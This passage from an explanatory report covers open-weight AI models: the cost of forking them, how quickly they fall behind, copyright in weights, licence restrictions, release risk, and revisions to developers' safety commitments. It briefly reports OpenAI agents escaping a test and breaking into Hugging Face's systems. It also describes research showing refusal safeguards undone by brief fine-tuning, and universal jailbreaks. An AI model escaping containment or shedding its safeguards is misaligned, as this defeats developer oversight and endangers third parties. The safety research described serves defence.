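| A model developer with MiniMax's computing budget | $141 million | $470 million |
| A model developer with Zhipu's computing budget | $216 million | $720 million |
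| A model developer with OpenAI's 2024 computing budget | $5 billion | $16.7 billion |

The calculation favours the fork, because it assumes that the successor would sell as well as Moonshot's own next model and leaves out the model developers' salaries. Even so, the lowest model budget is about nine times the cost of the larger search-engine team and fifty times that of the smaller one.

R and M are low for a model. A host can easily rename a model, and customers can often switch by changing a line or two of code. But this also makes E less certain, because customers can just as easily leave the host's successor if another developer releases a better one.

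The strongest objection to these figures is that a rival would not start from nothing. It would already have the weights, and further training is much cheaper than the whole research effort. A common rule of thumb puts the computation at

C = 6 × N × T

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and T is the number of tokens in the new training data. K3 uses about 104 billion parameters per token. Training it on another 2 trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations. With Denain and Wu's assumptions about the speed, efficiency and price of H800 chips, that would cost between $1.5 million and $7 million.

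A company that could afford Amazon's first OpenSearch team could afford this run. The difficulty is finding out which data and exercises improve the model without damaging it, and such experiments make up most of the budgets in the table. A rival could save some of that money by copying what has worked for others. Lambert argued that catching up is cheaper than leading, and that this partly explains how Chinese developers have done so well with less money. Denain and Wu looked for this effect in their figures and considered the evidence inconclusive. MiniMax put a larger share of its budget into final runs than OpenAI did, as a company copying proven methods might, but Zhipu's share was close to OpenAI's.

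A rival that keeps training old weights also has to keep the old design. Moonshot AI reported that K3's architecture and training methods used computing power about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's, so a company still improving K2 would need roughly 2.5 times as much computation for a similar gain. It could adopt K3's published design instead, but it would then lose most of the benefit of its K2 weights.

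### How quickly a frozen model falls behind

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, measured the gap between open and closed models in days in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). For each open-weight model, he looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

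Other measures give longer gaps. Mozilla estimated about 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete, and cited an average of four months from the research group Epoch AI. The gap is larger in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier.

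K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. A frozen model's score doesn't change, so by Raschka's measure it falls another day behind every day. K3 was 95 days behind when it came out in July and would have been 224 days behind by the same date in December.

Moonshot keeps the gap small by releasing new models often. In the year between K2 and K3, it also released K2.5 and, in November 2025, K2 Thinking, according to a table in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026). K3.1 Pro came 100 days after K3. A host that stayed on one version would be competing with a better Moonshot model within months, and probably with a new generation within about a year.

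Mozilla's data gives a rough idea of how far a frozen model would fall behind in ability, which a count of days does not show. The length of task that open models can handle, measured by how long a person would need, has been doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If the open-model trend continued for a year, a new open model would handle tasks about eight times as long as the frozen one could. Even at the closed models' slower rate, the tasks would be more than four times as long.

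Tests of particular models also show large gains in a single generation. Amazon (2026) tested several closed models on software tasks from its own businesses. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 55% and 41% of the tasks, while their successors, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, completed 81% and 85%. These tests are private, and results for other kinds of work may differ. On a public test of professional tasks in the same announcement, all four models scored between 83% and 91%.

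Nobody seems to have measured a search engine's decline in the same way. But a company that stayed on Elasticsearch 7.10.2 could search its logs just as well a year later, and a small team could supply the security fixes and features that version lacked.

A frozen model also keeps working as it did on the day of release, so a company that uses one to sort invoices may have no reason to replace it. In one respect the model is easier to maintain than the search engine. Its weight files normally hold only numbers, and the open source programs that run them, such as vLLM and SGLang, have their own maintainers. Falling behind newer models is a greater problem for hosts, whose customers compare the model with the latest releases. Those customers can move quickly. Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that open-weight models' share of the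 traffic through one service run by the data company Databricks rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November.

### Whether copyright protects weights

Elastic controlled its code through copyright, which clearly protects programs that people write. Whether copyright also protects model weights is much less certain, and the question appears to be untested in court.

American copyright law requires some human creativity. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that the effort of compiling a telephone directory was not enough for copyright. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a work must have a human author. Training a model takes a lot of money and effort, but a computation sets each weight, so both decisions make it harder to claim copyright in the weights.

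A developer could answer that people made many creative choices, such as selecting the data and designing the training. It could also compare weights to compiled programs, the machine-readable files that a computer makes from source code, because copyright protects those programs. The comparison is weak, because a compiled program translates something a person wrote, and weights do not translate any one text. The argument from human choices is better. Thaler had named a machine as the sole author of a picture, so the court did not have to decide how much human involvement would be enough.

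European Union law gives a separate right to people who invest heavily in a database. But the EU's Court of Justice held in 2004 that this investment must go into obtaining or checking existing data, not creating new data. Since training creates the weights, their developer might not qualify. Trade secret law protects information only while it stays secret, so it offers little help after a public release.

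If copyright does not protect weights, a licence has to rest mainly on contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who accepts the terms before downloading the weights has probably agreed, but someone who gets the files from a friend may not have. Moonshot's public licence would therefore be hard to enforce against people who never accepted it. Its signed agreements with hosts would still bind those hosts as ordinary contracts, whatever a court decided about copyright.

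Amazon drafted its licence for Ergo partly to work as a contract. Cornelißen noted that the licence names a Luxembourg company as the contracting party for users in most of Europe but does not specify which country's law applies or which courts would hear a dispute.

Some developers have adopted OpenMDW, a licence published by the Linux Foundation and written for this uncertainty. It gives users permission under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law, so they are covered whichever of these turns out to apply. Brand and Lambert described it as similar to Apache 2.0 but with better legal backing for AI models. The coding company Poolside has used it for its Laguna models, and Nvidia has used it for at least one Nemotron model.

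The uncertainty over copyright in weights mostly helps people who already have a copy. If no copyright exists, they do not need an irrevocable licence like the one that protected users of Elasticsearch 7.10, and a developer would have little to revoke. The uncertainty is bad for anyone who wants to use a copyleft licence to make later developers share their improvements, because those developers might not need a licence either.

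Whichever view is right, a model developer can change its terms with less resistance than Elastic faced, because it usually has no outside contributors. Moonshot's own staff trained K3. Outsiders can publish fine-tuned versions, but they don't normally submit changes to the official weights, so Moonshot needs nobody's permission to release the next version on different terms. A copyleft licence would not prevent this either, since a sole owner can offer its own work under another licence. The main exception is a developer that started from someone else's model and must follow that model's terms.

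### Products built by further training

Several companies have built successful businesses on other developers' weights. Cursor, which makes a program for writing code with AI, based its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, according to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm that writes about AI. Brand and Lambert reported that Thinking Machines, an American AI company, earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year from a service for fine-tuning open models. These companies can clearly afford further training.

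With K3.1 Pro, Moonshot kept the same base model and still cut the gap with closed models at release from 95 days to 64. If an outside company could do as well with the same weights, it could remain competitive until the base was out of date. Moonshot had its own data and experience, so the result doesn't prove that an outsider could. But an outsider with good data in one field, such as Cursor's records of how programmers work, might improve the model more in that field than its original developer would.

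A product like Composer is a derivative, and it becomes a fork only if its owner can keep improving it without the original developer's next release. A company that fine-tunes K2.5 today and plans to switch to a newer base model next year is in much the same position as one that builds an application on each new version of Elasticsearch. If Moonshot or its rivals stopped publishing weights, the company would have to develop K2.5 itself, or its product would fall behind. A company that improved K2.5 through several generations with its own research and data would have made a fork, as Amazon did with Elasticsearch.

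### Amazon's own model

The large clouds can afford to replace an open model entirely. Amazon released Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December 2026. Faisal reported that Amazon had assembled the team behind it only eleven months earlier. Peter DeSantis, the executive in charge, told the company's annual conference that customers wanted an American open-weight model partly because they worried about continuity of supply. Amazon had offered OpenSearch in response to a similar worry.

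Ergo is good but not the best. It completed 65% of Amazon's private software tasks, while K3.1 Pro completed 59%. But on an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis, K3.1 Pro scored 47 points and Ergo 38, according to Cornelißen. DeSantis acknowledged that Ergo was "not quite as good" as the latest closed models.

Ergo is a replacement for models like K3 rather than a fork of one. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch article that described it as Amazon's first internally developed open-weight model, which suggests that Amazon did not start from another company's weights. Amazon would have needed its own data, research staff and chips whether or not Moonshot had published anything. Customers may benefit similarly from having an alternative, but they have to test a different model and perhaps rewrite their instructions for it,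 whereas many of Amazon's Elasticsearch customers could move to software that behaved almost exactly as before.

Amazon has also adopted a restriction like the one it would face as a host of K3. Cornelißen reported that a company offering Ergo to others as a hosted model needs a separate contract with Amazon if its corporate group earns more than $20 million in twelve months. Moonshot uses the same threshold. Amazon lets other companies sell OpenSearch without this restriction.

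### Models that publish everything

A few projects publish nearly everything that went into a model. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, releases the training data, code and intermediate versions of its OLMo models. A Swiss public consortium did the same for Apertus, which it trained on public supercomputers. Outsiders can search the data for the cause of a fault, remove the data responsible and repeat all or part of the training. Like Amazon with Elasticsearch 7.10, they have the source material they need to modify and rebuild the product, but they must also pay for computing time.

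That cost can be modest. The Swiss team made Apertus 1.5 by training its 70-billion-parameter model on another 2 trillion tokens. By the same formula and prices as before, the computation would cost between $1 million and $5 million at commercial rates, close to the yearly cost of Amazon's first seven engineers. Apertus 1.5 is a new version rather than a fork because the original team made it, but another organisation could have done the same work from the same files.

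Fully open models have usually been smaller and weaker than the best open-weight ones, which limits what a fork could earn. The gap may be shrinking. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a family of models described as open source. The largest, with 375 billion parameters, beat four larger open-weight models on two benchmarks and came second on eight more. The comparison did not include K3, which is more than seven times its size.

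Companies have also had less reason to fork projects run by non-profit institutes or public consortia. These organisations have no hosting business to protect, so they are less likely to impose terms that would push a rival into funding a separate version.

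## Safeguards and use restrictions after weights are public

Elastic could not withdraw the licence on Elasticsearch 7.10, and this protected its users. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back either. If the model can help someone attack a computer network, the same permanence endangers other people, most of whom never downloaded the model.

A company that ran Elasticsearch 7.10.2 with a known flaw mainly endangered its own systems, so it had good reason to look for a fix. But someone who uses a model to break into other people's systems has no reason to install a safer version.

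In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, described what a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights. The developer of a closed model can look for misuse, improve its safeguards when people get round them, ban users and withdraw the model. A developer can do none of this with a copy of an open-weight model on somebody else's machine. UK AISI also counted permanence as a benefit of open weights, because users get a dependable model that no provider can alter or discontinue.

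Releasing weights is permanent more because of the copies than because of the licence. Apache 2.0's irrevocable grant adds a legal barrier, but even a developer that can end its licence cannot delete files from computers it doesn't know about. Eight days after Zhipu published GLM-5.3, noze counted 94,403 downloads of the model and another 74,544 of compressed versions from Unsloth. Far fewer people may have had a copy, but Zhipu had no realistic way of finding them all.

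Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests or to lack dangerous knowledge, and can write use restrictions into the licence.

### Training a model to refuse

Later training can weaken or remove a model's refusals, because refusal training mostly changes how a model responds and leaves what it knows in place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, reviewed earlier attempts to make such safeguards last. Several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, had consistently undone them. (A step is one small adjustment of the weights.)

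Fine-tuning can remove a safeguard by accident. Circuit breaking, one of the best earlier methods, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics. When O'Brien and colleagues trained models protected this way on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, the protection quickly stopped working. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own invoices could therefore remove a safeguard without noticing.

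The leading open-weight models of mid-2026 refused few dangerous requests as released, so there were few refusals to remove. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 would help to develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the safety organisation SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, while Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. The UK and US government institutes reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks either.

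Closed models have weak safeguards too. The research group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's refusals on many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can fix these models for every user at once.

Some companies now offer safeguards that run alongside a model. Mistral's Shieldstral, for example, is a small open-weight program that checks text and images against written rules. It could help a responsible host, but anyone running a model privately can leave it out.

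### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous material in the first place. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. A simple program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from research related to biological threats. For one model, they removed all the flagged documents, about 8% to 9% of the total. For another, they used a small classifier to restore harmless documents from among those flagged in the last phase of training. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

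*Deep Ignorance* used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of harmless biology knowledge related to weapons, to measure the effect of filtering the training data. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so the researchers removed questions that models could answer without reading the question. They also used a harder version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and their general knowledge did not noticeably suffer.

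The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of threat-related text, over ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. That is still a modest amount of training, since the tests took only about 17 hours on two H200 accelerators. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They thought good training material would be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests had cost more than $200,000 to make. Nobody knows how much this would hinder a determined group.

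The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it alongside the question. Adding circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences held up when the researchers both trained the models further and supplied documents. This weakness may matter less than it seems because, as O'Brien and colleagues pointed out, a person who can search for the information doesn't need the model to have learned it.

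It is hard to know how far these results apply to a model like K3, which has about 400 times as many parameters as the test models. Those models were not trained as chatbots, and a multiple-choice test measures knowledge of facts, not the ability to carry out laboratory work. By August 2025, several large developers had mentioned filtering their data, but none had explained precisely what it removed or how it judged the results.

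Filtering training data probably suits biology better than hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suspected that it works better for precise facts found in a small share of documents than for general tendencies such as producing abuse. Hacking draws on ordinary programming skill. Zhipu reports in its model card for GLM-5.3 that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and that its hacking skill grew faster than expected during later training. A filter on the base model's data would have done little to stop a skill the model was gaining through practice.

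### Use restrictions in the licence

Meta, Google and MiniMax have published models under licences that ban particular uses. Zhipu's licence for GLM-5.3 instead gives the company some control over who may host the model.

| Licence | Restriction | What the developer can do under it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Users must follow Meta's acceptable use policy | End the licence, after which the user must delete the model |
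| Gemma, before version 4 | Users must follow Google's prohibited use policy and pass it on to anyone they supply | End the licence and require deletion, or restrict use directly |
| MiniMax M3 | Users agree to avoid five kinds of use | The licence sets out no procedure |
| GLM-5.3 | Hosts in groups with revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review | Withhold approval for commercial use |

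Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), anyone who uses or distributes the model accepts the terms, including the acceptable use policy. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* go further by covering Gemma "regardless of the source" of the copy, as well as models that others train on its outputs to behave similarly. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if it reasonably believes someone has broken the terms. Google could do this on its own cloud, but the weights alone give it no connection to a private computer.

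Google even tried to use its licence to keep users up to date. In February 2024, Willison (2024) noticed that the original Gemma terms required users to make "reasonable efforts" to run the latest version. He disliked the clause because an update can break instructions a user has carefully tested, but he found it was not unusual. The current terms for older Gemma models have dropped this requirement. Elastic never needed such a rule because most of its users wanted the security fixes.

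MiniMax's licence for M3 prohibits illegal content, any military purpose, harming minors, harmful misinformation, and discrimination or hate speech. It does not specifically mention cyberattacks or biological weapons, though some of those uses would fall under the bans on illegal content and military use. The military ban would also cover armed forces acting lawfully, so the prohibited uses only partly match the most dangerous ones.

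Zhipu's clause is different because it applies before any misuse occurs. Zhipu decides the scope and method of the review, and the clause quoted by Brand and Lambert requires only that it decide them reasonably. The review could help if Zhipu used it to make hosts monitor their customers. But it covers only the largest companies, which probably have security teams already. It doesn't cover most specialist hosts, which earn far less than $10 billion, or criminal groups that run the model for themselves, which aren't hosts.

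A developer can realistically enforce these terms against a known business. It can end the licence, sue, or ask a website to remove a modified copy. Enforcing them against an anonymous user is harder because the developer first has to discover the misuse, and it has no record of what people do on their own machines. The terms are also unlikely to deter someone planning a serious crime. Doubts about whether copyright protects weights make enforcement harder still.

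None of these four companies appears to have publicly enforced these restrictions against someone who misused a model, though such cases could have ended privately. Nothing in the public record suggests that the terms have stopped a determined attacker.

### Becoming more open with fewer restrictions

Google dropped its use restrictions for Gemma 4 when it adopted Apache 2.0. In *Gemma 4* (2026), it said that developers wanted autonomy, control and clarity, and could now build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". Meta did the same with Muse Glimmer. Patience noted that Meta had dropped both its acceptable use policy and Llama's limit on very large companies, and thought the change was aimed at businesses that will not build a product on a licence with conditions.

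Both companies made a stronger commitment to openness and a weaker one to preventing misuse. Under the old terms, Google could end the licence of a company that used Gemma to produce material Google's policy prohibited. It cannot do that under Apache 2.0, which has no rule about harmful use, though criminal law still applies. Zhipu and MiniMax did the opposite. GLM-5.3 and M3 are less open than the companies' earlier MIT-licensed models but have conditions that those models lacked.

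The Apache releases probably reduce safety only slightly in practice, because the old restrictions were hard to enforce and the models are modest, with at most 31 billion parameters for Gemma 4 and 30 billion for Muse Glimmer. Choosing Apache would matter more for a model as capable as K3, mainly because the developer could no longer use the licence to restrict the large hosts that many people use.

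### The disagreement over open release

Supporters of open weights argue that people can examine a model properly only if they have the whole model. UK AISI said that some safety research, including work by its own staff, requires access to the weights. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study how safeguards fail. Organisations can also run an open model without sending private data to its developer, and no single company controls who may use it.

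Competition is also part of the argument. Zuckerberg wrote in an essay quoted by Fortune that restricting access to foreign open models would not be effective, and that the United States should aim to have the best ones. If he is right that users will turn to foreign models anyway, one company's restraint achieves little. His argument also suits Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising and loses little by giving away a small model.

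Opponents of open-weight releases worry most about irreversible mistakes. In *Import AI 465* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned of a shrinking gap between the "controllable frontier" and models that spread without control. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said after GLM-5.3's launch that open models with near-best hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Both men's companies sell access to closed models and would benefit from limits on open ones.

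A few weeks before Brockman's warning, OpenAI's own agents had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated, telling TechCrunch that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

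The arguments for and against releasing weights both have merit, and which is stronger probably depends on the kind of danger. Defenders can use a model that is good at hacking to find and fix flaws in their own software, if they have the time and staff. A model that helped someone make a pathogen would not give the public a comparably quick way to protect itself.

### How much risk a release adds

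A dangerous answer from an open model adds little risk if the same person could already get it from a search engine, an older open model or a closed one. The added risk is the difference between what people can do with the new weights and what they could do without them.

In biology, published comparisons suggest that some releases have added little to the capability already available from open models. OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well. Since those two models were already public, withholding gpt-oss would have kept little capability out of public hands. But the best models were within five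 points of the estimated score of human experts, so the older open models may already have added a good deal of capability. If every developer compares its model only with the last open release, each increase can look small even as the total keeps growing.

The gap between open and closed models in hacking has narrowed. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. A long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models it matched. The gap gives defenders some time to prepare. UK AISI cautioned that it could not predict from this result whether open models would match the unusually large advances closed models made in April 2026.

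The joint assessment of Kimi K3 was more reassuring, though not entirely. On ExploitBench, which asks models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target. With their safeguards off, the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone had given it initial access.

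*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* used the K3 results to suggest that open models might be less dangerous than people fear. But GLM-5.3 did much better than K3 in Zhipu's own tests.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Public since June 2026 | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Public since July 2026 | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | Public since August 2026 | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 76.5% |
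| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 78.0% |

*Scores from Zhipu's model card. They measure progress towards a working attack, not only complete successes.*

On this evidence, the GLM-5.3 release added more risk than the K3 release did. Someone without approved access to the strongest closed models could now download a model that did more than twice as well as GLM-5.2, and could remove whatever safeguards it had. The tests don't show how much harm this has caused, because UK AISI's simulated networks have no defenders responding to the attack, and none of the tests measured how many real attacks would have failed without an open model.

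### What a developer can still withdraw

After a release, the developer still controls its own hosted service, the official download page, and future updates and support. It may also be able to end its agreements with other hosts. The effect of these controls depends heavily on the model's size.

K3 needs at least twelve H200 accelerators, so most people can use it only through a host. If Moonshot and its partners stopped offering it, many casual users would lose access. Well-funded groups could still run their own copies, and so could hosts too small to need an agreement. But Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends running Muse Glimmer on people's own machines, so closing a hosted service would hardly affect anyone who had already downloaded it.

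Ending updates hurts honest users more than dishonest ones, because a business needs a model that keeps up with its competitors' models, while a thief needs only one that can get past a particular target's defences. An old model can become less dangerous over time, since newer models may help targets find flaws in their defences and improve them. The developer has little control over how quickly that happens.

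Developers and governments have much more power over a closed model than over one whose weights are public. SecureWorld's *Alert* pointed out that Anthropic or an American regulator could switch off the closed model Mythos, as happened in June 2026, but nobody could switch off downloaded copies of GLM-5.2. Customers who depended on Mythos faced the risk of a shutdown, which users of open weights avoid.

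The developer of an open model therefore has to act before it publishes the weights. Meta cited security when it withheld Muse Wonder. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest hacking models closed and require organisations to register to use them. Zhipu first offered GLM-5.3 only as a hosted service and planned two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners, but it released the weights after about eleven days. The delay gave those partners a short head start before anyone could download the model. According to The Next Web, Zhipu had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, so outsiders had no earlier policy to help them judge whether two weeks was enough.

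## How AI developers have revised their published safety commitments

A developer that keeps its model closed can still add safeguards, delay a release or switch the model off. It states when it will do so in a safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all published safety commitments and since changed important parts of them.

A safety commitment grants the public no rights, so when a developer adopts a new safety framework, the old one stops governing what it does. Elastic, by contrast, could not cancel the Apache licence on Elasticsearch 7.10, because everyone with a copy held that licence. The text of an old framework usually remains available. Anthropic (2026) lists every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023 on a public page, and a rival could copy any of them word for word. The copy would not bind Anthropic, whereas a copy of Elasticsearch 7.10 runs the same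 on anyone's machine.

A safety commitment has a similar legal status to Elastic's promise never to change its licence, and nobody made Elastic keep that promise. Some laws now require large developers to publish a safety framework, but the developers made all the commitments described here voluntarily.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, Anthropic had to protect it with a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level or ASL. ASL-3, which Anthropic first applied in May 2025, is meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. It includes filters that block dangerous requests and answers.

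Anthropic also wrote that if its models improved faster than its safeguards, its system required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in a sentence that PC Gamer later quoted. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the commitment covered both development and deployment. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still began by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

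On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Version | In force from | What Anthropic undertook to do if its safeguards were not ready |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pause the training of more powerful models |
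| 2.0 to 2.2 | October 2024 | Not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm |
| 3.0 to 3.4 | February 2026 | Delay in two situations that depend on its competitors |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July, defines two situations in which Anthropic must delay. Both concern a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that dramatically speeds up AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

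Under these conditions, Anthropic has no duty to delay if it is level with a careless competitor or can't tell how careful the competitor is. In a close race this is probably the most common position, and it is where the old commitment would have mattered most. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, which any company can do without a policy.

Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post published the same day, writing that its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic added that the federal government had done little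 about AI safety. It also doubted that one company could meet the highest security levels alone, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that described the top level as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's central reason for the revision was competition. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Firstpost reported that Anthropic gave Business Insider a shorter explanation, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

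### Earlier and smaller changes to the same policy

Anthropic had already loosened the policy twice in the spring of 2025. In version 2.1, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May that the company had just released Claude Opus 4 without meeting this requirement. On its history page, Anthropic mentioned a new promise to reconsider its thresholds but not the promise it had dropped. Obsolete added after publication that readers could find the deletion in a marked-up copy linked from that page, and Anthropic states it plainly in the current policy's changelog.

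In version 2.2, dated 14 May, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people its ASL-3 security had to stop. It reasoned that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that few employees could steal the weights. That may well be right, but Anthropic narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it, since it first applied ASL-3 to a model later that month.

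### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework rated models from low to critical in four areas of risk. Under it, OpenAI would deploy only models rated medium or below after safeguards, and would continue developing only those rated high or below.

OpenAI rewrote its safety rules in April 2025. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a model with High capability. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with Critical capability also needs such safeguards during development, and OpenAI committed to "halt further development" until it had specified those safeguards. An internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations, which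 OpenAI's leadership can reject.

The rewrite also added a clause that allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any such adjustment.

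Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and OpenAI's decision to remove the risk of mass persuasion from the framework. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its other policies, including limits on political campaigning. Fortune described the change as replacing mandatory tests with a voluntary consideration.

OpenAI and Anthropic both now take account of their competitors. OpenAI's requirements apply unless it can show that a competitor has changed the situation, whereas Anthropic has a duty to delay only if it can show that it is well ahead or that its competitors are careful. OpenAI must therefore keep its safeguards even when nobody knows what the other companies are doing, but Anthropic does not have to delay in that case.

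In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September and described stronger safeguards for the release. OpenAI had never placed a model at that level before. It applied its own threshold to an important product, which is evidence that the framework had some influence inside the company.

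OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework at the time, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A developer that revises its rules as a model approaches a threshold may be learning from experience, or it may be changing the threshold so that the model doesn't reach it. The existing wording already gave OpenAI wide discretion, since the duty to halt ends once OpenAI has specified the necessary safeguards, and OpenAI decides what is necessary. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded the preparedness team, which was responsible for this work, but the company says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

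### Google's list of forbidden uses

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that analysed drone footage. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue: weapons, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, technology likely to cause overall harm, and anything that went against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

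On 4 February 2025 Google replaced these principles with a version that has no such list. Google now promises to use human oversight and due diligence to keep its work in line with international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. Their post did not draw attention to the list's removal.

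Google could still refuse a particular weapons contract under the new wording. But employees who object to one can no longer point to a sentence that rules it out, as they could in 2024, and instead have to argue about how much oversight is appropriate.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, a researcher, led the new team for this work, called Superalignment.

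Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month that it had never received close to the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

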